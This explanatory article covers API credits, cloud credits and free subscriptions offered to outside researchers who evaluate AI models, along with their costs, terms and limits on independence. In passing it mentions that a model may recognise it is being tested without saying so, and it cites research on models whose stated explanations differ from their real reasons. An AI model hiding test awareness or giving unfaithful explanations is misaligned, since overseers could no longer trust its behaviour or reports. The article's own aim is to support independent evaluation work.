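# Researcher credits and subsidized compute for evaluating AI models

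## Why outside evaluators need subsidies and what forms these take

Researcher credits and subsidized compute are free or discounted access to AI models, or to the computers that run them, for people who test models but don't work for the companies that build them. A typical recipient is a university group that wants to know how safely a new commercial model answers medical questions. The model runs only on the developer's machines, so the group writes a program that sends questions through the developer's API (application programming interface, a channel for passing data between programs) and collects the answers. The developer charges for every exchange, so the group pays the company whose product it is checking. AI developers, cloud companies, universities, governments and charities run schemes that cover part of these bills.

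### Paying by the token

Developers generally bill API use by the token, with separate prices for input and output. A token is a piece of text of roughly four characters, or three-quarters of an English word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. In November 2026, OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gave the price of GPT-6.2 Astra as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. GPT-6.2 Sol cost a quarter as much. Reasoning models also generate text that the user never sees, which OpenAI bills as output. A one-word answer can therefore cost as much as a page, and a group cannot work out its bill in advance from the length of its questions.

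At Astra's actual prices, a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions would cost $84 to run once. If each question is 500 tokens long and the model uses 2,000 tokens to reason and answer, the test takes half a million input tokens, which cost $4, and two million output tokens, which cost $80. Most groups can afford that, but a score for one model means little without others to compare it with, and running five models five times each at the same price would cost $2,100.

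AI agents cost more to evaluate because they work in many steps, and the software around the model usually resends the whole record so far at each one. If each of 50 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 50,000. One attempt at one task then uses 1.275 million input tokens, which cost about $10. OpenAI's lower rate for text it has recently processed, $0.40 per million tokens on Astra, can remove most of that cost. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports that a single run of an agent benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) can cost over $2,800 before any such discount.

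Evaluators repeat runs because a model given the same task twice often does two different things. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on a test of fixing faults in real software. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, so a reported improvement of two or three points may be luck. Scores on single tasks vary more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents operating business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task and 0.10 on the same task two runs later.

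The number of repeat runs a group needs grows roughly as (σ/δ)², where σ is the scatter between runs and δ is the difference it hopes to detect, so halving δ quadruples the bill. The figures in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, fit this pattern. Detecting a score gap of 0.0095 takes about 20 runs of each agent, and detecting a gap of 0.0053 takes about 66. With only three runs each, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28 to 44 percent of possible draws.

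Those contenders were very close, though. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of agents that speed up software, ran eight agents three times. Their scores shifted between rounds, but the same agents finished first, second and last every time, with the best averaging 36 percent and the worst 12. A group can sort strong models from weak ones with a few runs, but it probably needs more to tell whether this month's version is slightly safer than last month's.

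The runs reported in the final paper account for only part of the spending. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of ten government members, advises evaluators to test prompts and settings on one set of questions and report results on another. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the questions for tuning. A second model often grades the answers, which uses more tokens. The network recommends small trial runs first to catch mistakes before they become expensive. It expects outside evaluators to be short of resources but has no settled advice yet on what they should cut.

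### What independence requires

A bigger budget alone would not make the group independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation as work in which evaluators use their own judgment about methods and interpretation, and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. Besides this freedom, evaluators need the practical ability to run and repeat their tests, and enough institutional continuity to keep assessing models over time.

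Adan and colleagues treat all three as necessary, and meeting one doesn't guarantee the others. A group that can publish freely may still lose its access later, and a well-equipped group may need approval to publish its findings. The standard is demanding, since a single good study on a year's worth of credits doesn't meet it. The demand for continuity still makes sense because developers keep replacing their models, so last year's tests don't cover the current ones. Naming the infrastructure supplier as a possible source of influence also matters, because the company that supplies API credits is often the developer being tested.

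### The forms of support

API credits are a prepaid balance that the holder can spend only on one company's models. They are the most direct subsidy for testing closed models, but they let the evaluator see only the model's inputs and outputs. That is enough for many purposes, such as checking whether a model recommends the right dose, but it is a poor basis for finding out what the model has not put into words. For instance, a model may recognize that it is being tested without writing this in its answer, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still considers measuring such unspoken awareness an open research problem. In its comments on draft EU rules for inspecting general-purpose models, the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, argued more broadly that testing through an API cannot by itself identify some systemic risks, and that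 inspectors need a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Because credits are tied to one company, comparing four companies' models also takes four grants, or one grant and a good deal of cash.

Subsidized computing time lets a group run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It does not let the group run closed models, because it lacks their weights. The subsidy can be cloud credits, which pay for machines and services rented from a cloud company, or a compute allocation, which is time on a shared computer, usually counted in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour). With an open-weight model, the group can read and alter the model's internal activity, or retrain the model to see whether its safeguards survive. It can also rerun the same test years later, because it has its own copy of the weights.

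The resources needed to test closed and open models are measured in different units. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that when Stanford researchers published the HELM benchmark in 2022, testing one model took $85 to $10,926 in API fees if it was closed and 540 to 4,200 GPU-hours if it was open. When evaluators run a model themselves, a faulty setup can also make it perform worse than the version its developer released, without their noticing. Some projects need both kinds of support. Testing an agent built on a closed model requires API credits to run the model and may also require rented machines on which the agent carries out its tasks.

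Seats, which are easy to mistake for API credits, are free or discounted subscriptions to a chat product. OpenAI's July 2026 announcement, *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, promised free access for 100,000 researchers through 2027. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes the offer that opened on November 23, which gives an approved researcher three seats for up to 12 months. A seat may be a real help to a chemist, and an evaluator can use one to probe a model by hand or get help writing a benchmark's code.

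Running the benchmark takes a script that sends thousands of questions. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and *Europe Terms of Use* forbid users to extract output automatically or programmatically, and its *Business Terms* allow data extraction only as permitted through the APIs. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) rule out bots and scripts unless the user has an API key or Anthropic has explicitly agreed. The reason is at least partly commercial, since a flat fee works when customers use the service intermittently. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped subscribers from running outside agent tools on their monthly plans. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Subscription Shift Signals New AI Pricing Era* reported the explanation of Boris Cherny, head of Claude Code, that Anthropic had never designed subscriptions for continuous, automated demand.

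Unlike credits, cash can pay salaries, and it can buy tokens from any developer and time on any cloud. Adan and colleagues count resources as the evaluator's own if no provider can withdraw them at will during the funded period. By that test, a charitable grant qualifies, while a provider's credits qualify only in part. The test slightly overstates the independence that cash provides, since a group that spends its grant on API tokens still needs an account that the developer can suspend. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as "unpredictable and insufficient" and proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund. A pooled fund could make evaluators less dependent on any one company, though the money would still come from the industry.

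### One grant, from application to expiry

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program lets researchers apply for up to $1,000 in API credits. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must work in a country where OpenAI offers its API, and must either have an active affiliation with a university or other research organization or be a nonprofit that conducts research. The company reviews applications in March, June, September and December, checking whether the proposal fits the program's research priorities and whether the applicant is genuine. If the medical group applied in early October, soon after the release of the model it wants to test, it would have to wait until December for a review.

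The group therefore waits until December for a review and, if its application succeeds, about four to six weeks more for the credits, which arrive around January. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program* application page says the last step takes up to four weeks from the decision. An applicant who just misses a review can wait more than four months, and by then a newer model may be out.

Once the credits arrive, the group can spend them on any of OpenAI's publicly available models, but not on unreleased ones. At Astra's prices, $1,000 covers eleven full passes of the invented 1,000-question test. The group may also run into rate limits, which cap how much an account can send in a given time. A free-tier account has to register a payment card to become eligible for higher limits, even though the credits cover its use.

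The credits belong to the account and institution named in the application, so a researcher who moves to another university cannot take them along. Having credits also doesn't make OpenAI more tolerant of tests that look risky, because it holds researchers to the same usage policy as other customers. If the group's questions about poisons lead OpenAI to suspend its account, the group's recourse is to appeal through the help center.

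Unspent credits expire after 12 months, and OpenAI neither grants extensions nor tops up grants that run out early. In both cases the group must submit a new application, with an account of its progress if it wants additional funding, and wait for the next quarterly review. A group could keep renewing for years, but the company whose models it tests decides each time whether to approve the application, which gives the group little continuity.

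### Four questions for any program

In choosing whom to support, OpenAI is especially interested in researchers with little money, but it also screens proposals against its own priorities. These aims would conflict if a group with little funding proposed to study a question OpenAI didn't welcome.

The terms of support set how long it lasts, what the holder may do with it, and who can take it away. Adan and colleagues examined the published terms of the programs that African evaluation projects had used and found that none offered long-term access that renews automatically. None of the commercial programs disclosed its rules on what researchers may publish.

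Whether the support is enough depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make. For example, $1,000 might be enough to determine which of two very unequal models is better, but not enough to distinguish two close ones.

The last question, how dependence on a provider affects the research, is the hardest to answer. Even if the provider censors nobody, a researcher who hopes for another grant may choose a question that is easier on the provider. Outsiders are unlikely to notice, because there is no paper to read when nobody proposed the study.

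## OpenAI's and Anthropic's credits for researchers

OpenAI and Anthropic give researchers free use of their models through several programs with confusingly similar names. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program support research on AI itself. The others are mainly for scientists who want to use a model in their own field, for instance to read papers or analyze genetic data. These science programs are newer and much larger, and one of them is also quite useful to evaluators.

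### How OpenAI chooses its grantees

OpenAI chooses who gets its $1,000 grants partly by topic. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* lists eight areas of interest, including alignment (whether an AI's objectives match what people want), fairness, misuse, AI's effects on society and the economy, and generalization (how well models cope with tasks unlike the ones they learned from). Each area comes with sample questions. Some are about evaluation, such as how people could misuse the API, while others are closer to product development, such as which interface designs make a model easier to use. A group testing models' medical answers would probably apply under societal impact, where one sample question is how AI affects different domains and groups of people.

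OpenAI's application portal has a different list, which also includes interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, and robustness, which covers how a model behaves when its input is odd or hostile. The absence of robustness from the other list probably doesn't matter much to researchers looking for a model's worst failures, because OpenAI describes the portal's questions as illustrative and welcomes proposals on others. Interpretability is an odd area to support with API credits. One sample question is whether researchers can extract knowledge that a model holds but doesn't express, and most such work examines a model's internal activity, which the credits don't give access to.

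OpenAI also encourages early-career researchers to apply, but it doesn't explain how it weighs an applicant's need against fit with its priorities. Its program pages don't include an acceptance rate, number of awards or list of recipients, so outsiders can't check whether poorer applicants are more likely to receive credits or whether proposals on awkward subjects are rejected more often. In *After the Award* (2026), Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, coded the published terms of ten academic access programs as they stood on September 19, 2026, and found that seven, including OpenAI's, reported nothing about how grantees used their awards or what came of them.

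Applicants OpenAI turns down may not learn that they were rejected, or why. In its FAQ, OpenAI promises an email after each review, but its publication policy page says it will contact only those it selects. OpenAI doesn't promise reasons on either page. A group rejected because of its topic therefore can't tell whether the topic was the problem or there were too many good applications that quarter, so it doesn't know whether to rewrite the proposal or resubmit it unchanged.

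### What OpenAI's grantees may test and publish

A researcher who takes up OpenAI's question about misuse usually has to attempt misuse, most obviously by sending the model requests for, say, malicious code and recording how often it complies. But the usage policy still applies to grantees, and the program pages describe no way to clear a test plan with the company beforehand. OpenAI may well be lenient with people whose proposals it has approved, but it doesn't promise to be, and it doesn't offer to extend a grant for time lost to a suspension.

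The rules on publishing are more favorable to critics. OpenAI asks applicants to read its *Sharing & publication policy* first. In it, the company says that the wider world should be able to evaluate its products and find their weaknesses, including safety and bias problems, and that it therefore welcomes research publications about its API. Neither the policy nor the FAQ nor the application page requires researchers to get approval before publishing.

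OpenAI's publication policy includes a reservation about papers on security or misuse, for which the company "may want to take appropriate actions to protect our users." OpenAI doesn't define these actions. It probably means fixing the flaw or blocking the prompts that exploit it, but the wording is loose enough that a cautious grantee can't rule out having their account suspended or being pressed to remove a passage from the paper. Adan and colleagues, in their table of access programs, list OpenAI's publication terms as undisclosed. That is a little unfair, since the policy is public, but it does leave unclear what OpenAI might do about the most contentious papers.

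OpenAI also asks researchers to report safety and security problems immediately through its Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program, so that the company learns about flaws before other people exploit them. This is ordinary practice in computer security, but it can make an evaluation harder to check. OpenAI may fix the flaw before the paper appears, and anyone who then repeats the test will get a different result. The publication policy sets no waiting period between the report and the paper, so whether a researcher has to wait depends on the disclosure program's rules.

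The policy is stricter for social media. People who post a model's output must check it by hand, label it as AI-generated, and leave out anything that breaks OpenAI's content policy or might offend others. Safety papers often print offensive or dangerous answers as evidence, which seems to be allowed because the policy's paragraph on research doesn't repeat the ban. But a researcher who posts the same example to publicize a paper might break the rules. OpenAI probably never intended this, since the policy's suggested wording for disclosing AI help still names GPT-3, a model from 2020, and most of the text is about livestreams and short stories.

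### Anthropic's credits for safety research

Anthropic began giving selected researchers access to its model Claude in 2022, before it sold the model to the public, according to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*. It chose people who worked on safety or AI's effects on society. Its External Researcher Access Program now provides API credits for safety and alignment research.

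Two studies have coded the published terms of Anthropic's program. Adan and colleagues, who read the terms in December 2025, report that support covers a single project and that researchers must apply again for anything further. They also found that the program, like the other commercial programs in their study, discloses no terms on publication. Nine months later, Lavinda found no stated duration and no measure of use or results. Neither study recorded how much money a grantee gets.

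The findings on duration look solid for Anthropic, although both studies have weaknesses. Adan and colleagues also wrongly list the duration of OpenAI's grants as undisclosed, though OpenAI states that it is 12 months. Lavinda used AI models to help code each program in two separate passes, which often disagreed on matters of interpretation. The passes agreed on duration for all ten programs and recorded OpenAI's correctly.

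A missing end date makes planning difficult. A group that wants to run the same safety test on every new Claude model for two years can't tell from Anthropic's published terms whether one award would last for the whole study or run out after the first model. OpenAI's 12-month limit is too short for such a study, but the group would know when to look for other funding.

Anthropic set clearer publication terms in a separate pilot, in which outside groups studied data on how people use Claude. It could review their papers only for users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Partners were otherwise free to publish, even when the findings were inconvenient for the company. A company and its critics may disagree about what is accurate, but the partners knew roughly what Anthropic could object to. Researchers who receive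 ordinary credits would benefit from a similar list, or from a plain statement that Anthropic claims no right of review.

### AI for Science

Anthropic's biggest advertised grants are for people who use Claude to do science. Anthropic initially focused its AI for Science program on biology and the life sciences, hoping to speed up work such as discovering drugs and analyzing genetic data. It has since backed "hundreds of projects," according to *Claude Team plan for scientists*, Anthropic's sign-up page for free subscriptions.

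Anthropic says on its help page that it will apply up to $20,000 in credits to a successful applicant's account "for a 6-month period." That is the total for the six months, although The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program* reported up to $20,000 a month.

The maximum has since risen. According to the technology news site DIGIT, Anthropic held a special call in mid-2026 for projects using Claude Science, its application for researchers, and offered up to 50 projects as much as $30,000 each in credits. On August 27, 2026, Anthropic announced credits of up to $50,000 per project in the main program and invited applications from more scientific fields. The official rules, which it had updated two days earlier, give no figure and leave the amount to Anthropic.

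Anthropic's $50,000 is fifty times OpenAI's maximum, so an evaluator might consider applying. Computer science is an eligible field, and the August announcement says that any researcher can apply, although the help page still asks applicants to be affiliated with a research institution. The selection criteria are a bigger obstacle because, besides scientific merit and potential impact, Anthropic scores "technical feasibility," which it defines as the value of its model to the project. A biologist can argue that Claude will speed up the analysis of a genome, but an evaluator who wants to find out where Claude fails would find it harder to make a case on that criterion, however good the study.

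Reviewers also screen applications for biosecurity, to make sure the research couldn't help someone cause harm. This is sensible for a program that funds biology, but it may turn away evaluators who want to measure how much a model helps with dangerous biology. In August, Anthropic said that its Claude Fable models would continue to block professional queries about biology and drug development, and that researchers in biology and chemistry would have to use its Opus models instead. A grantee testing Fable on such questions would therefore learn little about what the model could do without the block.

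Anthropic's official rules exclude legal residents of Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia, Sudan and Syria, and of Crimea and the two self-declared republics in eastern Ukraine. OpenAI's country rule has a similar effect.

The same rules impose some unusual obligations on winners, who must let Anthropic use their names, photographs and voices in advertising, worldwide and forever, except where the law forbids it. They must also take part in surveys and interviews, which Anthropic may analyze and publish in anonymized form. Anthropic can cancel the program at any time, and participants agree not to bring claims if it does. The rules don't prevent anyone from publishing a critical paper, and they contain no clause on approval of publications. But the publicity clause is a bigger drawback for evaluators than for chemists, because an evaluator whose face appears in a company's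 advertisements will have trouble persuading readers of their independence.

Anthropic doesn't exempt red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults, from its usage policy. It says that it takes action whenever an organization's prompts reach its "violation rate thresholds," which the help page doesn't state. If the rate is the share of prompts that break the rules, as the name suggests, red-teamers could easily reach the thresholds. A test of whether Claude refuses dangerous requests might consist almost entirely of forbidden prompts, while an ordinary business may send one in many thousands. Anthropic says it refuses exemptions to keep a free, high-volume program sustainable, and checking every red-teamer's plans would indeed take staff time. It could perhaps check a few, since it already reads every application.

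### The Fellows Program

Anthropic also supports outside researchers through the Anthropic Fellows Program for AI Safety Research, which it launched as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, with a first cohort in March 2025. Under the original terms, Anthropic provided funding and matched each fellow with one of its researchers for six months of full-time work. Fellows were not Anthropic employees. The company wanted each fellow to produce a research paper as first or joint first author.

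Anthropic's mentors led the projects, in areas the company had selected. One area was the evaluation of dangerous capabilities, so a fellow could spend six months on much the same subject as an independent evaluator, but without the same freedom to decide what to study and how. Anthropic was open about this, and said that earlier collaborations had sped up progress toward its own safety priorities.

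For someone new to the field, a fellowship is probably worth far more than $1,000 in credits, because it comes with an income and an experienced supervisor. Such collaborations can also produce unflattering results. Anthropic's list of earlier ones includes a paper on language models whose written explanations don't match the real reasons for their answers. But a fellow who suspects a problem outside the chosen areas has to persuade a mentor that it deserves attention. Under Adan and colleagues' definition of independence, the fellows' work therefore counts as in-house research done by outside staff.

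### Free subscriptions for scientists

In 2026 both companies began giving free subscriptions to large numbers of scientists. OpenAI's ChatGPT for Academic Researchers started in July, and the first institutions included the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and the École normale supérieure in Paris. According to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access*, each place was roughly equivalent to a year of ChatGPT Pro, which costs $200 a month. That is $2,400 at list price, more than twice the largest Researcher Access grant. Each successful applicant could also invite four colleagues, who counted toward the program's 100,000 places.

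OpenAI restricted the first round to universities with high research activity, which ruled out the independent nonprofits that can apply for its API credits. By August 10, more than 13,000 researchers had requested up to 65,000 seats in total, and OpenAI decided to fill the first 10,000 seats by lottery among the eligible applicants.

At the launch of its lottery, OpenAI said that its strategy was "not to decide which scientific problems deserve attention." In the Researcher Access Program, however, it checks every proposal against its research priorities, so it has more control over the topics of people who study its models than over those of people who use them for physics. A lottery might also work well for evaluation grants. OpenAI could confirm that applicants are genuine and their proposals competent, then draw names, which would leave it no opportunity to pass over an embarrassing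 study. Some weak proposals would win and some excellent ones would lose, but each grant would be only $1,000.

In *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, dated November 16, OpenAI doubled its target to 200,000 researchers and announced 50,000 new grants, awarded first come, first served. By then the pilot had reached 20,000 researchers in 33 countries, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026). The new grants provide three seats each, enough for 150,000 people, but the seats are for ChatGPT Plus, a cheaper subscription than Pro. The value of the whole program has therefore probably grown by much less than the target.

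Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use of these seats, according to *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), which analyzed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 people in OpenAI's program. All three authors work for OpenAI or have a paid contract with it, but they classified actual messages, and the result is unsurprising. The program supports scientists who use AI in their work more than it supports research on AI itself.

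Anthropic's version began on August 27, 2026, with places for 10,000 scientists. The head of a research group at a university or nonprofit institute applies and can then add the rest of the group, up to 25 seats in all. Standard seats are free, and premium seats, which allow five times as much use, cost $15 a month. The University of Maryland's *Claude Team for Scientists*, a guide for its staff, gives the regular prices as $20 and $100.

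The discount lasts for 12 months. The plan then renews automatically at the price in effect at that time unless the group cancels, according to Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026). Anthropic may also withdraw the discount from a group that doesn't use Claude for 90 days. Requests that Claude's systems decline to process don't count as use, which will matter mainly to red-teamers.

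Until October, Anthropic's seats were no better for automated testing than other chat subscriptions. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* explains that the company added monthly API credits to several subscription plans on October 7. The scientists' plan is one of them, with $20 a month for each standard seat and $100 for each premium seat, according to Anthropic's help page *Claude Team plan for scientists*. The group shares one balance, which can't exceed $500 a month.

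A group with 25 free seats would get $500 in API credits every month, or $6,000 over a year if Anthropic keeps the arrangement and the group spends the full balance each month. A group of five could reach the same limit by paying $75 a month for premium seats. Either group's yearly total would be about six times OpenAI's maximum research grant. The groups wouldn't have to propose a topic, since Anthropic checks only eligibility, usually within seven business days.

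This may be the best offer from either company for a computer science laboratory that wants to test Claude, although Anthropic designed it for another purpose. Its monthly cap is awkward for evaluators, who may spend nothing for weeks while they write a test and then need several thousand dollars at once. Groups outside the sciences, such as lawyers studying how models handle legal advice, may not qualify.

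A university's approval process can also delay access. Lavinda had won a 25-seat scientific workspace and wanted to use it with supervised students. The university's policy told staff to contact the information technology department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. Lavinda did, and received an automatic ticket number but no further reply in the next 18 days, or by the time the paper came out. This is a single first-hand account, so it doesn't show how common such delays are. But delays matter under Anthropic's plan because the 12 months start when the group signs up, whether or not its university has given permission, and a group that waited 90 days without using its seats could lose the discount altogether.

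### Model weights

None of these programs includes access to a model's weights. When OpenAI announced its seats, Axios noted that researchers who study AI have asked for the weights and the training data, which the program does not provide. They argue that limited access hinders independent evaluation, safety work and attempts to reproduce results. OpenAI and Anthropic reply that restricting access to the weights helps prevent misuse.

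The companies are right that handing out copies of a model's weights is risky, because anyone who has a copy can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't get it back. But evaluators don't necessarily need copies. A company could keep the weights on its own machines and let approved researchers run tests there. Anthropic did something similar with usage data in its pilot, where the raw conversations never left its servers and outside researchers never saw them. Doing this for weights would take engineers' time and careful security, and the company would still control who got access. It is still a reasonable compromise, and the risk of misuse doesn't explain why the companies' ordinary research programs don't offer it.

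Credits give researchers only limited access to models. Anthropic's AI for Science grants don't cover fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new examples) or unreleased models. Anthropic reserves unreleased models for a very small number of partners who test them before release.

### Google, Cohere and other developers

Some other developers run similar schemes, though nobody seems to have made a full list. Adan and colleagues recorded the programs that African evaluation projects had used as of December 2025. The programs included research credits from Google Cloud, a Google academic program for its open-weight Gemma models, and research grants from Cohere For AI, the research arm of the Canadian developer Cohere. Researchers had to compete for all three.

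xAI and the French developer Mistral don't appear in that table, or among the 15 programs that Lavinda considered in September 2026. This is weak evidence that they offer nothing. Adan and colleagues looked only at what a dozen African projects had relied on, and Lavinda's list was mostly American. An evaluator who wants to compare models from all of these companies should probably budget to pay for at least some of them.

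## Cloud credits and awards that pass through universities

Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers and sell access to AI models from several developers, so one grant of cloud credits could in principle pay for tests of Claude, Gemini and an open-weight model. But the companies use research credits mainly to bring scientists' computing onto their clouds, and it is often unclear whether the credits cover another company's model. Some universities also hand out credits they have bought or been given, and these awards can be much larger.

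### What the cloud companies offer

Google's offer is the most predictable. According to its *Application guidelines*, a faculty member or postdoctoral researcher can receive one award of up to $5,000, and a PhD student can apply for up to $1,000 every year. Google accepts applications all year and generally decides within six to eight weeks, so a group testing a new model would often get a decision sooner than it would through OpenAI's quarterly reviews. As of 2024, Google also accepted applications from nonprofit research institutions, but only in countries on its list.

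Google's credits expire after 365 days, and recipients may spend them only on the research in their proposal. Faculty can't renew the award and can qualify for another only by referring two other researchers to the program, which suggests that Google sees the credits partly as a way to find customers. These limits make the program poorly suited to testing each year's new models.

The number of GPU-hours a $5,000 award buys depends on the machine. At an assumed price of $4 per GPU-hour, it would buy 1,250. The HELM benchmark took 540 to 4,200 GPU-hours per open model in 2022, so the award might cover two models at the low end of that range or less than a third of one at the high end.

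Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company, has more generous stated terms. It limits students to $5,000 but sets no cap for full-time faculty and research staff. The credits last a year. Reviews typically take 90 to 120 days, and AWS won't speed them up. Applicants must belong to an accredited research institution, which may exclude small independent evaluators, and AWS can't process applications from greater China.

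The purpose of Amazon's program is a bigger problem. The "benchmark" tests that AWS lists among the projects it supports are tests of whether research runs well on its cloud, not tests of AI models. AWS wants finite projects, such as building a tool that other scientists can share, and it rejects requests to fund a lab in general or to continue established research. An evaluator could probably get credits to build a public testing tool, but running it on every new model for several years looks like the ongoing work that AWS won't support.

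Microsoft suggests using its Azure Research Credits to try out an idea, move existing research to the Azure cloud or build research tools, and asks researchers to fill in a contact form. It doesn't publish the amount, eligibility rules, duration or renewal policy, so a group can't budget for the credits until Microsoft replies.

Microsoft Research used to run a program better suited to evaluators. *Accelerating Foundation Models Research* describes grants that gave academics access to leading models on Azure, partly to develop new evaluation methods. The successor program is narrower. *Agentic AI Research and Innovation* lists twelve academic projects and names a Microsoft researcher alongside each academic lead. One project, led by Diyi Yang at Stanford, studies risks that emerge when AI agents work together. This is useful safety research, but a company researcher is involved, as with Anthropic's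 fellows.

### Paying for closed models with cloud credits

Whether a credit covers a model can depend on which company sells it. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, Anthropic sells its own models, while AWS sells Alibaba's Qwen models, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. AWS's general credit terms exclude purchases through AWS Marketplace, its shop for other companies' products, unless AWS authorizes them. AWS has authorized startups to spend their credits on outside developers' Bedrock models, even though those charges go through the Marketplace.

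AWS doesn't mention a similar exception for researchers, so research credits probably pay for rented machines, and perhaps for Qwen on Bedrock, but not for Claude. A public university can't use startup credits instead, because AWS doesn't give them to organizations that governments substantially fund. A new evaluation company might therefore find it easier than a state university to test Claude with AWS credits.

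Microsoft's general terms for sponsored Azure accounts similarly exclude other companies' products and anything from its marketplace, though they don't mention research credits by name. Yadav (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, told a startup customer that sponsorship credits work for models that Microsoft bills directly. Azure's catalog doesn't label these models, so a customer can run up a bill by mistake. The credits Microsoft gave to a US government pilot program cover every model in the catalog, including OpenAI's, except those that require its marketplace. A researcher with Azure credits can probably test OpenAI's models, but should get written confirmation about other companies' models.

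Google's description of what its credits buy, "most computing services," settles nothing about models either way.

An evaluator who buys a model through a cloud company must follow the developer's rules as well as the cloud company's. A customer who uses Claude on Bedrock, for example, agrees to Anthropic's commercial terms and usage policy, and Anthropic can suspend access for violations.

People who accept AWS's promotional credits must keep "in strict confidence" whatever they learn about its services by using them, including information about security. Read literally, this would bar a researcher from publishing a test of one of Amazon's own models on Bedrock. AWS probably meant the clause to cover the engineering of its cloud, but it contains no exception for research.

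AWS also requires recipients to get its written consent before they say anything public about the credits. Scientific papers normally disclose their funding, so researchers would have to ask AWS for permission to do this. AWS may use recipients' names to promote the program. Google's approach to disclosure is much better, since it asks researchers to acknowledge the credits and suggests a sentence they can use.

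### Universities that choose the recipients

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) gives Stanford researchers up to $100,000 in Google Cloud credits, twenty times Google's own maximum. Google donates the credits and HAI chooses the recipients, according to Stanford HAI's *Google Cloud Credit Grants*. HAI considers a project's likely impact, need for cloud computing, potential for collaboration across disciplines and fit with the institute's interests, which include AI's effect on people and society. A test of models' medical answers should fall under that interest.

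HAI doesn't attempt a detailed technical review. That is sensible for grants of up to $5,000, which require only a one-paragraph application, but it seems too little for $100,000. HAI also prefers projects that make distinctive use of Google's cloud, which puts researchers who could run the same test anywhere at a disadvantage. The credits last one year without extensions, and HAI may give less than a researcher requests because demand is high. In 2022, HAI ran a similar program with Microsoft, offering up to $50,000 for use on Azure, and again made the decisions itself, according to Stanford HAI's *Azure Cloud Credit Grants*.

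Stanford's Center for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine and Imaging (AIMI) also offered up to $20,000 a year in Google credits, but a joint committee of AIMI and Google judged the proposals. Recipients also had to be willing to present their results at Google's corporate meetings, according to Stanford AIMI's *AIMI-Google Cloud Credit Program*. A group that wanted to test one of Google's medical models would therefore have had good reason to prefer HAI. AIMI has since paused the program.

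Researchers at the University of Toronto can compete for credits to use Claude. Anthropic has committed 10 million Canadian dollars to research in Canada, largely as credits, with $1 million for each partner institution, according to BetaKit's *Anthropic commits $10 million to Canadian institutions for AI research*. The University of Toronto Data Sciences Institute's *Claude API Credit Award* offers up to $10,000 for projects using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and up to $100,000 for other research, so ten of the largest awards would use up Toronto's share.

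The institute's committee reviews the proposals. Applicants need a research post at the university or a partner institution, and must have won or applied for an outside grant in the past three years. The institute adds no restrictions on the use of Claude beyond Anthropic's own. Its example of suitable work comes from the life sciences, and reviewers consider how well a project matches the program, so an evaluator would have to explain why testing Claude fits the program. The application includes a question about how the group will maintain safe AI practices, where a red-teamer can describe the plan in advance. But Anthropic could still suspend the account even if the committee had approved the project.

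The Connecticut AI Alliance, a consortium of 21 colleges and universities, distributes credits funded by the state's Office of Higher Education. Its first round, in 2026, supported 34 projects at 13 institutions, according to the alliance's *AI Computing Access Program*. Research awards typically run from $2,000 to $25,000, and smaller awards support teaching.

Recipients can use Gemini, OpenAI and Claude models through Google's Vertex AI service. They can also request GPUs on Google's cloud or on a cluster at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. A professor could therefore compare three companies' closed models with an open-weight one, which would otherwise require several grants. The main drawback is the tight schedule. Applications for spring 2027 are open from December 1 to 14, 2026, the consortium will announce awards by January 8, and recipients must spend them by June 30.

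Faculty from the member institutions score each proposal on a 30-point scale and write brief comments. Reviewers don't take part in decisions on applicants from their own institution. The consortium's program office then makes the awards, also considering how they are distributed across the state and its institutions, according to Connecticut AI Alliance's *CAIA AI Computing Access Program* (2026). Rejected applicants may receive feedback, which OpenAI doesn't promise.

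### What changes when a university decides

If HAI makes the decision, a researcher who expects to embarrass Google doesn't have to persuade Google to support the study. This gives the researcher more independence, but HAI still depends on the donor. It tells recipients that reporting the value of their grants is important to its ability to continue and expand the program. HAI now has to worry about the next gift instead of the researcher, though one awkward paper probably matters less to an institute with many projects.

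Connecticut's arrangement is better in this respect because the state pays Google as a supplier. Some dependence remains, since developers can still enforce their usage policies. Toronto's credits are still only partly the evaluator's own by Adan and colleagues' test, because awarding them through a university doesn't change who can withdraw them.

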